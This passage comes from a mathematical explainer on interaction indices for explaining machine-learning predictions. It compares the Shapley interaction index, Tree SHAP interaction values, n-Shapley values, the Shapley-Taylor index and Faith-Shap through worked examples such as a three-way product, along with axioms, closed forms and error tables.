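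The partnership condition is easier to defend on its own merits, but it is still a choice. Fujimoto and colleagues also describe the chaining interaction index of Marichal and Roubens, which satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom and agrees with the Shapley value on single inputs. This index gives each pair in the three-way product a score of ⅔. An analyst can also start from a different single-input value, such as the Banzhaf value, which weights every context equally. The recursive axiom extends it to a Banzhaf interaction index. The Banzhaf and Shapley interaction indices agree on the three-way product, but in a four-way product each pair scores ¼ under the Banzhaf index and ⅓ under the Shapley index.

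### Why the scores exceed the output

The output of the three-way product changes by 1, but its three pair scores sum to $\tfrac32$. The shares of the single inputs, ⅓ each, already add up to 1. They divide the whole joint effect equally, so the pair scores count that effect again. The shares, the pair scores and the trio's score add up to 3½.

The duplication starts with two inputs. In the running example, the shares of 3 and 4 use up the total of 7, and the pair's score of 4 brings the sum to 11. With more inputs it grows quickly. If one adds the scores of all non-empty sets in a $t$-way product, the sum is

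$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \binom{t}{s} \frac{1}{t-s+1} = \frac{2^{t+1} - 2}{t+1},$$

which for ten inputs comes to 186.

The pair scores need not add up to the total because they are shares from three games that cannot all take place together. One game merges inputs 1 and 2, another merges 1 and 3, and the third merges 2 and 3. In each game, the merged pair gets a share of ½ out of 1, and the remaining input gets the other half.

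### Subtracting the scores from the shares

An analyst who wants one list that adds up can take the interactions out of the shares. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, do this with SHAP interaction values, as part of their Tree SHAP method for models built from decision trees. They arrange the numbers in a square matrix with one row and one column per input. Each pair occupies two cells, and each cell gets half the pair's score:

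$$\Phi_{ij} = \Phi_{ji} = \tfrac12\, I(ij).$$

The diagonal cell, which they call the main effect, contains whatever is left of the input's share:

$$\Phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \ne i} \Phi_{ij}.$$

Every row then sums to the input's share, and the whole matrix sums to the change in output.

One of their toy models illustrates the arithmetic. It predicts a disease risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average risk is 20. Knowing that the patient has one symptom raises the expected risk to 40, and knowing that they have both raises it to 80. The pair's score is $80 - 40 - 40 + 20 = 20$, and each symptom's share is 30. In the matrix, each symptom has a main effect of 20 and each of the two cells for the pair contains 10, for a total of 60.

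Lundberg and colleagues showed this tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an even split. This gives some support to equal shares. But participants could assign points only to the two symptoms, so the result doesn't show whether people would prefer to report the 20 separately.

The recursive reading also makes the scores practical to compute. For each input $j$, Lundberg and colleagues run their algorithm for shares twice, once with $j$ fixed as present and once with $j$ fixed as absent, and subtract. The running time is therefore that of the shares multiplied by the number of inputs. For other kinds of model, an exact score generally requires all $2^n$ outputs, so analysts estimate it from a sample. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2023) rewrites the index so that every output contributes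 to every score, with a weight that depends only on the size of the subset of inputs present and its overlap with the set being scored. One run of the model can then update all the scores. Earlier sampling methods used random orders of the inputs, and each order gave information only about sets whose members were next to each other in it, which for ten inputs means 9 of the 45 pairs.

### Corrections for any order

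The matrix stops at pairs. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extend the correction to any order of explanation. They call the results n-Shapley values, where their $n$ is the order. Writing $k$ for the order, since $n$ already counts the inputs, their definition is

$$\Phi^k_S = \begin{cases} I(S) & \text{if } |S| = k, \\[4pt] \Phi^{k-1}_S + B_{k-|S|} \displaystyle\sum_{\substack{K \subseteq N \setminus S \\ |K| = k - |S|}} I(S \cup K) & \text{if } |S| < k. \end{cases}$$

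The $B$'s are the Bernoulli numbers, with $B_1 = -\tfrac12$, $B_2 = \tfrac16$ and $B_3 = 0$. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that these coefficients keep the sum equal to the output change at every order.

The calculation starts from the Shapley value at order 1. Moving to order 2 adds the pair scores and subtracts half of each from both its members, which gives Tree SHAP's matrix with the two cells of each pair combined. Moving to order 3 adds the trio scores, subtracts half of each from the pairs inside the trio, and returns a sixth to each of its single inputs. The three-way product goes through all of these steps:

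| Numbers reported | Each single input | Each pair | Trio | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw index, all sets | ⅓ | ½ | 1 | 3½ |
| Order 1 | ⅓ | none | none | 1 |
| Order 2 | −⅙ | ½ | none | 1 |
| Order 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At order 3 the numbers are the Möbius terms. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that this happens whenever the order reaches the number of inputs, and that if a model has no interactions above some order, the n-Shapley values of that order recover its components exactly. So if raising the order changes the existing numbers, the model contains interactions that the lower-order report could not represent.

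At order 2, every input in the three-way product has a main effect of −⅙, though no input ever lowers the output. This is one of the admissible solutions of $3a + 3b = 1$, with a negative $a$ and an interaction budget of $\tfrac32$. Raising the order can shift the negative scores to larger groups of inputs without removing them. In a four-way product at order 3, the single inputs correctly get 0, but each pair gets −⅙ and each trio gets ½.

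### The inflation objection

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that these results show a fault in the index. In a product of $n$ inputs, each pair scores $1/(n-1)$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so their scores sum to $n/2$, or 5 for ten inputs, while the output changes by 1. Rescaling all the scores by one factor cannot correct this, because the inflation depends on the number of inputs in the interaction, and a model can contain interactions of several sizes. If the model has no interactions larger than pairs, there is no inflation.

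Their main illustration is a linear model with a three-way cross,

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3,$$

where each input is 1 if present and 0 if absent. They expect main effects of 1 and a joint effect of $c$ divided equally among the three pairs, which is what their own Shapley-Taylor index gives. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair $c/2$, or $3c/2$ in total. They then derive main effects by the same subtraction as in Tree SHAP. Each share is $1 + c/3$, so the main effect is

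$$1 + \frac{c}{3} - \frac12\left(\frac{c}{2} + \frac{c}{2}\right) = 1 - \frac{c}{6}.$$

Dhamdhere and colleagues mistakenly give the main effect as $1 - c/3$ in their preprint. It should be $1 - c/6$, which makes the main effects and pair scores sum to $3 - c/2 + 3c/2 = 3 + c$, as efficiency requires. With $1 - c/3$, they would sum to only $3 + c/2$. The main effect therefore turns negative when $c$ exceeds 6. The version published in 2020 still gives the threshold as 3.

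The slip changes the threshold but not the objection. At $c = 9$, each input adds 1 by itself and 10 when the other two are present, yet its derived main effect is −0.5. The Möbius terms show where the negative number comes from. A term of size $t$ gives each member a share of $m(T)/t$. The member belongs to $t-1$ pairs within the set, each with a score of $m(T)/(t-1)$, and the correction subtracts half of every score. The main effect is therefore

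$$\Phi_{ii} = m(i) + \sum_{\substack{T \ni i \\ |T| \ge 2}} \left(\frac{1}{|T|} - \frac12\right) m(T).$$

The bracket is zero for pairs, so the correction removes pairwise interactions exactly. For larger sets, it removes more than the share contained, by a sixth of the joint term for a set of three and by 0.4 of it for a set of ten.

The index can be defended as a measure of a set's average interaction that was never meant to divide a total. Its history supports this defense, since Grabisch and Roubens introduced it because a player's value does not reveal whether players gain by cooperating, and they cared about the sign of the average. Researchers in multicriteria decision making, where criteria take the place of inputs, use it in the same way. In *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018), a positive index means that criteria combine roughly like a minimum, so all of them have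 to be good, while a negative index means that they combine roughly like a maximum, so one good criterion is enough.

Suppose every input is present independently with probability $p$. As $p$ rises from 0 to 1, the expected output moves from $v(\emptyset)$ to $v(N)$. Each input's share is the average, over $p$, of the slope of the expected output with respect to that input's own probability. The shares add up to the whole change because first derivatives along a path add up to the change in a function. A pair's score is the average of a second derivative, the rate at which one input's slope changes with the other's probability. In the three-way product this rate equals $p$, so its average is ½. Pair scores need not add up to the whole change, because second derivatives lack this additive property.

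This answers the complaint about the raw scores, as long as nobody adds them up. It works less well for the corrected versions, which are meant to divide the total. Fumagalli and colleagues consider efficiency a desirable property in machine learning, and an analyst will naturally read the diagonal of Tree SHAP's matrix as the effect of each input apart from its interactions. That reading is wrong for the three-way product, because the diagonal contains −⅙, while an input present by itself leaves the output at 0.

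## The Shapley-Taylor index: one total divided between single inputs and sets

The −⅙ on that diagonal appears because Tree SHAP computes the scores first and then restores efficiency by subtraction. Dhamdhere and colleagues instead make efficiency an axiom of their Shapley-Taylor index. They keep linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, drop the recursive axiom, and add a rule that excludes larger interactions from the scores for smaller sets. Unlike the Shapley interaction index, the Shapley-Taylor index depends on the order of explanation $k$.

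It isn't obvious that single inputs and sets should share one total. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, point out that this would make little sense in a game, where the aim is to pay the players and a pair is not an extra player who could be paid on top of its two members. But a model's inputs are not paid, and Gevaert and Saeys regard direct and interaction effects as separate parts of what the model does, so a pair can have a part of its own.

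### The formula

For a set below the chosen order, the index is the discrete derivative at the empty set, which is the Möbius term. For a set at that order, it is a weighted average of the discrete derivatives over all contexts:

$$I^k_S(v) = \begin{cases} \delta_S v(\emptyset) & \text{if } |S| < k, \\[4pt] \dfrac{k}{n} \displaystyle\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1} \delta_S v(T) & \text{if } |S| = k. \end{cases}$$

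At order 2, the main effect of an input is therefore $v(i) - v(\emptyset)$, the change it makes alone. Tsai and colleagues consider this too limited a description of an input.

The weights in the second line add up to 1, but they favour small contexts. For a pair, all contexts of size $t$ together get a weight of

$$\frac{2(n-1-t)}{n(n-1)}.$$

For a pair among ten inputs, the Shapley-Taylor index gives a weight of 1/5 to the empty context and 1/45 to the context that contains all eight other inputs. The Shapley interaction index gives each context size the same weight, 1/9.

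For the pair 12 in the three-way product, the contexts without and with input 3 have weights of ⅔ and ⅓, so

$$I^2_{12} = \tfrac23 \cdot 0 + \tfrac13 \cdot 1 = \tfrac13.$$

No input changes the output on its own, so the main effects are 0 and the three pairs split the total of 1 equally. This is the solution $a = 0$, $b = \tfrac13$ of $3a + 3b = 1$.

The interaction budget at order 2 follows from very few outputs. Since the main effects are the solo effects, the pairs must make up the rest:

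$$\text{budget} = v(N) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i} \big[v(i) - v(\emptyset)\big].$$

With ten inputs, these are 12 of the 1,024 outputs. The other 1,012 affect only how the pairs divide the budget.

### One random ordering at a time

Like the Shapley value, the index is an average over random orders of arrival. At order 2 the procedure has four steps.

1. Give each input its solo effect $v(i) - v(\emptyset)$. This number is the same in every ordering.
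2. Put all the inputs in a random order.
3. For each pair, collect the inputs that precede both of its members, and compute the pair's discrete derivative in that context.
4. Repeat with new orderings and average each pair's results.

For the three-way product in the order 3, 1, 2, input 3 precedes both members of the pair 12, so this pair gets 1. The pairs 13 and 23 each contain input 3, which comes first, so no input precedes both of their members and they get 0. In any ordering, the pair formed by the last two inputs gets the whole 1. Each pair comes last in two of the six orderings, so its average over the orderings is again ⅓.

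The Shapley-Taylor index gives more weight to small contexts because of the third step. Other inputs can arrive between the two members of a pair, and these do not count as context. The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as a single input, so every other input comes either before both members or after both.

The numbers from a single ordering already add up to the change in output, so an estimate from a few sampled orderings has the right total even if its individual entries are inaccurate. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that their own sampling method also preserves the total for this index. Gevaert and Saeys further conclude that an analyst can average over orderings with unequal probabilities and still have an efficient index. This permits a version that uses causal orderings, as asymmetric Shapley values do. If only the order 1, 2, 3 is allowed in the three-way product, the pair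 23 gets the whole total. By a classical theorem for single inputs, a weighted average of marginal contributions is efficient only if it comes from a probability distribution over orderings. Gevaert and Saeys leave open whether the same holds for sets.

As with the Shapley interaction index, an exact calculation needs all $2^n$ outputs. One ordering of ten inputs gives a value for all 45 pairs but requires 56 outputs, and Fumagalli and colleagues consider this kind of sampling very inefficient. Dhamdhere and colleagues also suggest picking out a few influential inputs with an ordinary attribution method and computing the index only among those. This can miss inputs with strong interactions. An input that adds 1 alone and has a joint term of −2 with another input has a Shapley share of $1 - 1 = 0$, so the attribution method would not pick it out.

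### Where larger interactions may go

The added rule is the interaction distribution axiom. It concerns the unanimity game of a set $T$. For every proper subset $S$ of $T$ with fewer than $k$ members, the axiom requires

$$I^k_S = 0.$$

A pair's interaction cannot appear in the main effects of its members. At order 3, a five-way interaction can appear under trios but not under pairs or single inputs.

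The five axioms determine the index, and the proof has the same structure as the one for the Shapley value. It starts with the unanimity game of a set $T$ with $t$ members. The dummy axiom assigns zero to every set that contains an input from outside $T$, so only subsets of $T$ can receive a nonzero value.

If $t$ is smaller than $k$, the new axiom gives zero to all the proper subsets of $T$, and efficiency gives the 1 to $T$. If $t$ is at least $k$, the new axiom gives zero to all subsets smaller than $k$, and the index assigns no number to sets larger than $k$, so the subsets of $T$ of size $k$ share the 1. There are $\binom{t}{k}$ of them, and symmetry makes their numbers equal, so each gets $1/\binom{t}{k}$.

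Linearity then settles all other cases. For a set $S$ of size $k$,

$$I^k_S(v) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{m(T)}{\binom{|T|}{k}}.$$

This shows that at most one index can satisfy the axioms, and the random-ordering procedure produces one that does. For any ordering in the unanimity game of $T$, the set of the last $k$ members of $T$ to arrive has derivative 1, and every other subset of size $k$ has derivative 0.

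At order 2, a pair's number contains its own term, 1/3 of each three-way term it belongs to, 1/6 of each four-way term and 1/45 of each ten-way term. In the Shapley interaction index, those fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/9.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn separate the fifth axiom into two requirements. Under the first, an interaction of size $k$ or less is attributed only to its own set. Under the second, which they call "top-distributing", an interaction larger than $k$ is attributed only to sets of size $k$. The first is hard to object to, but it does not determine the index, even together with the four standard axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe a modified version of Recursive Shapley that also satisfies these conditions. For the three-way product at order 2, it gives 1/9 to each input and 2/9 to each pair. Only the second requirement rules this method out, and that requirement is a choice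 about where to assign interactions too large to receive their own attribution.

Top-distribution does not require equal division either, if a method uses more information than $v$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's gradient-based method, Sum of Powers, gives larger interactions only to sets of size $k$ but divides them according to the exponents. For $x_1^{100}x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, with a baseline of zero, the Shapley-Taylor index gives ⅓ to each pair. Sum of Powers gives about 0.495 to each pair containing the first input and about 0.01 to the remaining pair. The earlier reservation about exponents and input scale applies here too.

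### A Taylor series in the probability of presence

The second half of the name refers to a Taylor series. The series does not expand the model in the values of its inputs. It uses the multilinear extension of the value function, which Owen introduced in 1972. Suppose each input $i$ is present with probability $q_i$, independently of the others. The multilinear extension is the expected output:

$$V(q) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} v(S) \prod_{i \in S} q_i \prod_{i \notin S} (1 - q_i) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} m(T) \prod_{i \in T} q_i.$$

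The second form holds because a Möbius term contributes exactly when all its members are present. Now give every input the same probability $p$ and write $h(p) = V(p, \dots, p)$, so that $h(0) = v(\emptyset)$ and $h(1) = v(N)$. Expanding $h$ around $p = 0$ gives

$$v(N) - v(\emptyset) = \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \frac{h^{(j)}(0)}{j!} + \int_0^1 \frac{(1-p)^{k-1}}{(k-1)!}\, h^{(k)}(p)\, dp.$$

The $j$-th term of the series is the sum of all Möbius terms of size $j$, and these are the index's numbers for sets below the top order. The integral is the remainder, which contains everything the first $k-1$ terms leave out. Because $V$ is linear in each probability separately, differentiating twice with respect to the same input gives zero. Only derivatives with respect to $k$ different inputs survive, so the remainder splits into one piece for each set of size $k$:

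$$I^k_S(v) = \int_0^1 k(1-p)^{k-1}\, \frac{\partial^k V}{\prod_{i \in S} \partial q_i}(p, \dots, p)\, dp.$$

For the three-way product, $V = q_1q_2q_3$ and $h(p) = p^3$. The slope of $h$ at zero is zero, so the main effects vanish and the remainder is the whole output. The derivative for the pair 12 is $q_3$, which equals $p$ on the diagonal, and the pair's piece is

$$\int_0^1 2(1-p)\, p\, dp = \tfrac13.$$

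The Shapley interaction index is the integral of the same derivative without the factor $2(1-p)$, and it equals ½. The factor is largest near $p = 0$, where few inputs are present.

A truncated Taylor series normally discards its remainder and is accurate only near the starting point. Here the top-order numbers include the remainder, so the total is exact at any order. The Taylor analogy explains the formula well, but it gives no reason to start from $p = 0$. If we expanded around $p = 1$, where every input is present, the main effects would be the removal effects. In the three-way product, each input would get 1 and each pair −⅔, which also sum to 1. The interaction distribution axiom rules out that expansion because it does not allow the trio's term to contribute to the single inputs, so accepting the axiom means accepting the empty set as the starting point.

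### Raising the order

At order 1 there are no smaller sets, so the first line of the formula never applies, and the second line is the Shapley value. At order $n$ the only set of full size contains every input, so every number is a Möbius term. The table shows the index between order 1 and order 3 for two models of three inputs. One is the three-way product, and the other is a majority vote that outputs 1 when at least two inputs are present. The vote's Möbius terms are 1 for each pair and −2 for the trio.

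| Order | Product: each input, each pair, trio | Majority: each input, each pair, trio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⅓, none, none | ⅓, none, none |
| 2 | 0, ⅓, none | 0, ⅓, none |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, −2 |

From order 2 upwards, the main effects stay the same, and so does the total assigned to interactions, which is 1 in both models. Raising the order only redistributes this total among sets. In general, a set's value stops changing once the order exceeds its size. The n-Shapley values lack this stability, and their main effects for the product change at every order.

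The drawback appears in the second row, where the two models have identical reports at order 2 even though removing one input reduces the product's output to zero and leaves the majority's unchanged. In the product, ⅓ is a pair's share of the trio's term. In the majority vote, it is the pair's own term of 1 minus ⅔ from the trio's term. Dhamdhere and colleagues concede that the top-order numbers are "reductive" in this way, since they combine interactions of size $k$ with all the larger ones. A higher order reduces the mixing but makes the explanation longer. For ten inputs, order 3 adds 120 numbers to the 55 at order 2.

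Dhamdhere and colleagues use majority votes as evidence for the Shapley-Taylor index. With three voters, the Shapley interaction index gives every pair a score of zero, which they find unexpected in a model that consists entirely of interaction. But the joint effect of two voters is +1 when the third is absent and −1 when the third is present. The Shapley interaction index weights these two cases equally, which gives zero, while the Shapley-Taylor index weights them ⅔ and ⅓, which gives +⅓. The positive sign comes from the weights, and a reader cannot tell from either score that the effect reverses.

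Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest that top-distributing methods may suit an analyst looking for strong interactions of one particular size. That advice is safest when interactions among more inputs than that are weak. A ten-way term of 4.5 adds 0.1 to each of its 45 pairs, and the order-2 index does not separate this 0.1 from a joint effect that two inputs produce by themselves. Computing order 3 as well can help, because any change in a pair's value between the two orders must come from interactions among three or more inputs.

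## Faith-Shap: main effects and interactions fitted to every subset

At order 2, the Shapley-Taylor numbers add up to the model's output for single inputs and for the full set, but for a subset of five inputs their sum can be far from the output. Tsai and colleagues designed Faith-Shap to reduce these errors. It fits main effects and interactions together, so that for every subset $S$ the numbers assigned to the sets inside $S$ add up as closely as possible to $v(S)$.

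### Shapley values as a weighted fit

The idea extends a known property of the Shapley value. Suppose an analyst wants to predict the output for every subset from one number per input:

$$v(S) \approx v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i.$$

With ten inputs, ten numbers have to match 1,024 outputs, so there will usually be errors. The analyst can look for the shares with the smallest weighted sum of squared errors,

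$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{0 < |S| < n} \mu(|S|) \Big( v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \Big)^2, \qquad \mu(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\, (n-s)},$$

among all shares that add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. The solution is the Shapley value. Tsai and colleagues credit this result to a 1988 paper by Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) brought it into machine learning with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by linear regression.

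In the two-input example, the errors for the two single-input subsets add up to 4 whether or not the inputs split the joint term equally. But the sum of their squares is smallest when the split is equal, which gives the Shapley shares of 3 and 4.

The formula for $\mu$ divides by zero when the subset is empty or full. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, interpret these infinite weights as constraints, so the prediction must be exact for both subsets. The other weights are proportional to $1/\binom{n-2}{s-1}$, which is largest when the subset contains one input or all but one. With ten inputs, a subset of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a subset of five.

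The dummy axiom explains the choice of weights. Take the product of two inputs and add a third that the model ignores. Let the third input have a share of $c$, so that the other two have $(1-c)/2$ each, and let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights of subsets with one and two inputs. The weighted squared error is

$$w_1\Big[\tfrac12(1-c)^2 + c^2\Big] + w_2\Big[\tfrac12(1+c)^2 + c^2\Big],$$

and its slope at $c = 0$ is $w_2 - w_1$. The ignored input gets zero only if the two weights are equal, as they are under $\mu$ when $n = 3$. With more weight on the single-input subsets, it would get a positive share.

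Kernel SHAP solves the same problem on a sample of subsets. Covert and Lee suggest sampling each subset together with its complement, which they found made the estimates converge faster. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proves that this paired sampling gives exactly the same Shapley estimates as also fitting every pairwise interaction. The simplest case shows why this is plausible. Once a pair's joint term is divided equally between the two inputs, the remaining error is half that term on subsets containing exactly one of them, and zero on all others. If a subset contains exactly one of the two inputs, so does its complement, so the error is the same on both and cancels when the regression compares them.

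### From a line to a polynomial

Faith-Shap keeps the weights and gives the prediction more terms. At order $k$, every set $T$ with up to $k$ members has a number $I_T$, which enters the prediction for $S$ when all members of $T$ are in $S$:

$$\min_{I} \sum_{0 < |S| < n} \mu(|S|) \Big( v(S) - \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq S \\ |T| \le k}} I_T \Big)^2$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad I_\emptyset = v(\emptyset), \qquad \sum_{1 \le |T| \le k} I_T = v(N) - v(\emptyset).$$

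The prediction is a polynomial of degree $k$ in the variables $z_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 when input $i$ is present and 0 otherwise. The two constraints make the prediction exact for the empty and full sets, as the efficiency axiom requires. At order 1, this is the problem above, and its solution is the Shapley value.

In the three-way product at order 2, the regression picks one solution of $3a + 3b = 1$, where $a$ is each single input's number and $b$ is each pair's. The prediction is $a$ for a subset of one input and $2a + b = a + \tfrac13$ for a subset of two. The model outputs 0 in both cases, and with three inputs the weights are equal, so the quantity to minimize is

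$$3a^2 + 3\big(a + \tfrac13\big)^2.$$

The minimum is at $a = -\tfrac16$, which makes $b = \tfrac12$. The main effects sum to $-\tfrac12$ and the pairs to $\tfrac32$, for a total of 1.

| Inputs present | Model output | Prediction from Shapley value | From Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | From Faith-Shap, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | 0 | ⅓ | 0 | −⅙ |
| two | 0 | ⅔ | ⅓ | ⅙ |
| three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
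| Sum of squared errors | | 5/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Faith-Shap halves the squared error of the Shapley-Taylor index in this model by spreading the error over all six partial subsets. The Shapley-Taylor predictions are exact for single inputs and wrong by ⅓ for pairs. The absolute errors sum to 1 under both methods, as they would for any $a$ between $-\tfrac13$ and 0. Preferring Faith-Shap here therefore depends on squaring the errors, which penalizes one large error more than two errors half its size.

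### Fitting in place of a fifth axiom

Tsai and colleagues call an index faithful if its values solve a least-squares problem of the above form for some choice of positive weights, which must be finite for every subset except possibly the empty and full ones. They prove that Faith-Shap is the only faithful index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency.

The linearity axiom holds for any weights. Symmetry holds exactly when the weights depend only on the size of the subset, and efficiency holds exactly when the empty and full sets have infinite weight. The dummy axiom then fixes the remaining weights, as it did in the example with an ignored input.

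The Shapley-Taylor index and the n-Shapley values also satisfy the four axioms, so the fitting requirement is needed to single out Faith-Shap, just as the interaction distribution axiom singles out the Shapley-Taylor index in its theorem. Tsai and colleagues consider fitting the more natural requirement, and they write on their conference poster that the recursive axiom behind the Shapley interaction index "has almost no physical meaning". A good fit has a plain meaning, since anyone can compare the predictions with the model's outputs. But the theorem also assumes squared errors and a single regression that determines all the numbers at once.

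The second assumption matters because there are other ways to set up a regression. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) proves that the pairwise scores of the Shapley interaction index also solve a weighted least-squares problem. Its approximation starts from the Shapley values and adds the pair scores, so the scores do not depend on the order of explanation. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) says that the Shapley interaction index lacks the kind of optimality guarantee that Faith-Shap has. That is correct for the regression Tsai and colleagues chose, but the index is optimal for a different one.

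An analyst can also include only the interactions that seem likely to matter in the regression, instead of every set up to a given order. For the three-way product, fitting only the three inputs and the pair 12 gives the pair a score of 1, inputs 1 and 2 a main effect of −⅙ each, and input 3 a main effect of ⅓. The pair's score was ½ when all three pairs were included, so it depends on which other sets the analyst includes.

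Fumagalli, Witter and Musco prove that the Shapley value can be recovered from any such list by dividing each fitted interaction equally among its members:

$$\phi_i = I_i + \sum_{\substack{T \ni i \\ |T| \ge 2}} \frac{I_T}{|T|}.$$

For input 1 this gives $-\tfrac16 + \tfrac12 = \tfrac13$ with either list. When the list contains every set up to order $k$, the result follows from the four axioms, so it also holds for the Shapley-Taylor index and is no reason to prefer Faith-Shap. For a partial list, the result depends on the regression.

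### The closed form

Solving the regression by hand is practical only for small or symmetric models, but Tsai and colleagues found a formula for the solution in Möbius terms. For a set $S$ with $s$ members, where $1 \le s \le k$,

$$I^k_S(v) = m(S) + (-1)^{k-s}\, \frac{s}{k+s} \binom{k}{s} \sum_{\substack{T \supset S \\ |T| > k}} \frac{\binom{|T|-1}{k}}{\binom{|T|+k-1}{k+s}}\, m(T).$$

The Faith-Shap value of a set is its Möbius term plus a correction from interactions among more than $k$ inputs. If the model has no such interactions, the correction is zero and the polynomial reproduces every output exactly. Faith-Shap, the Shapley-Taylor index and the n-Shapley values are then identical. The indices differ only in how they represent the larger interactions.

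The coefficients in the correction depend only on the sizes of $S$ and $T$. Kim and Lee use this fact in an exact algorithm that handled 20 inputs, which have about a million subsets, in under ten seconds. The algorithm starts from the model's outputs, so the model still has to be run on every subset first.

For a pure interaction of $t > 2$ inputs, one can derive the order-2 numbers directly from the regression. Efficiency requires $ta + \binom{t}{2} b = 1$. Using this to eliminate $a$, the prediction for a subset of $s$ inputs becomes

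$$sa + \binom{s}{2} b = \frac{s}{t} - \frac{b}{2}\, s(t-s).$$

The first part is the straight line that the Shapley value would give. The second part is a curve that lowers the line between the two ends, and $b$ sets its depth. The model outputs 0 for every partial subset, so the whole prediction is error. All subsets of size $s$ together have a weight proportional to $1/(s(t-s))$, and the quantity to minimize is

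$$\sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \frac{1}{s(t-s)} \Big( \frac{s}{t} - \frac{b}{2}\, s(t-s) \Big)^2.$$

Differentiating with respect to $b$ produces a factor of $s(t-s)$ that cancels the weight. What remains is the condition that the errors, counted once per subset size, add up to zero:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \frac{s}{t} = \frac{b}{2} \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} s(t-s), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{t-1}{2} = \frac{b}{2} \cdot \frac{t(t-1)(t+1)}{6}.$$

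Hence

$$b = \frac{6}{t(t+1)}, \qquad a = -\frac{2(t-2)}{t(t+1)}.$$

The closed form gives the same values and shows that adding inputs outside the interaction does not change them. The next table lists these values for three products. Its last three columns give each index's weighted squared error, which Faith-Shap minimizes, as a percentage of the error of the Shapley value alone.

| Inputs in product | Main effect | Each pair | Interaction budget | Error, Faith-Shap | Error, Shapley-Taylor | Error, n-Shapley |
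|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.167 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 17% | 33% | 18% |
| 10 | −0.145 | 0.055 | 2.45 | 36% | 59% | 105% |

Faith-Shap must have the lowest error because the columns use its own criterion, so the size of the gaps is more informative. For three inputs, Faith-Shap and the n-Shapley values are identical. For ten, the pair scores of the n-Shapley values are so large that their predictions are slightly worse than those of the Shapley value, which uses no pairs.

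Faith-Shap's interaction budget is $3(t-1)/(t+1)$, which exceeds the total change in output but is always less than three times that change. The n-Shapley budget of $t/2$ grows without limit, so Faith-Shap has a milder form of the inflation that Dhamdhere and colleagues criticized. Although Faith-Shap is fitted to every subset, it fits a ten-way product poorly, predicting about 0.65 when nine inputs are present and the model outputs 0.

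Changing the order changes the existing numbers, because Faith-Shap refits all of them whenever new terms become available. In a four-way product, each input receives ¼ at order 1, −⅕ at order 2, 1/20 at order 3 and 0 at order 4. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues regard this dependence as a disadvantage because it obscures how reports of different orders relate.

### Negative main effects in models that only rise

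No input ever lowers the output of the three-way product, yet each has a main effect of −⅙. If the main effects were zero, efficiency would require ⅓ for each pair, and the prediction for any two inputs would be ⅓ too high. Lowering each main effect by $\varepsilon$ means raising each pair by $\varepsilon$ to preserve the total. A subset of two inputs contains two main effects and only one pair, so its prediction falls by $\varepsilon$. The prediction for a single input, which had been exact, becomes $-\varepsilon$. The total squared error is smallest at $\varepsilon = \tfrac16$.

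The negative number therefore corrects the pairs' overestimate on smaller subsets and should be read together with them. Taken alone, it misrepresents the effect of adding an input. The same problem arises in the linear model with a three-way cross, where Faith-Shap and Tree SHAP give identical main effects.

Another way to see where the negative sign comes from is to ask which contexts the index uses. For sets at the top order, Tsai and colleagues express Faith-Shap as a weighted average of discrete derivatives. In terms of the multilinear extension $V$, with every input present with probability $p$, a pair's number at order 2 is

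$$I^2_{ij} = \int_0^1 6p(1-p)\, \frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial q_i\, \partial q_j}(p, \dots, p)\, dp.$$

The factor $6p(1-p)$ is largest when half the inputs are present. For a pair among ten inputs, contexts with four of the other eight inputs have a total weight of about 0.15, while the empty context and the one containing all eight have about 0.055 each. The Shapley-Taylor index, by contrast, gives the most weight to the empty context.

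Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues object that nobody knows an exact expression of this kind for the lower-order numbers. At order 2, however, the closed form leads to one for the main effects:

$$I^2_i = \int_0^1 (4 - 6p)\, \frac{\partial V}{\partial q_i}(p, \dots, p)\, dp.$$

We can check this on a $t$-way product, whose derivative is $p^{t-1}$. The integral is $\tfrac{4}{t} - \tfrac{6}{t+1}$, which equals 1 for a single input, 0 for a pair and $-2(t-2)/(t(t+1))$ for larger products. This matches the closed form, and by linearity the result holds for every value function.

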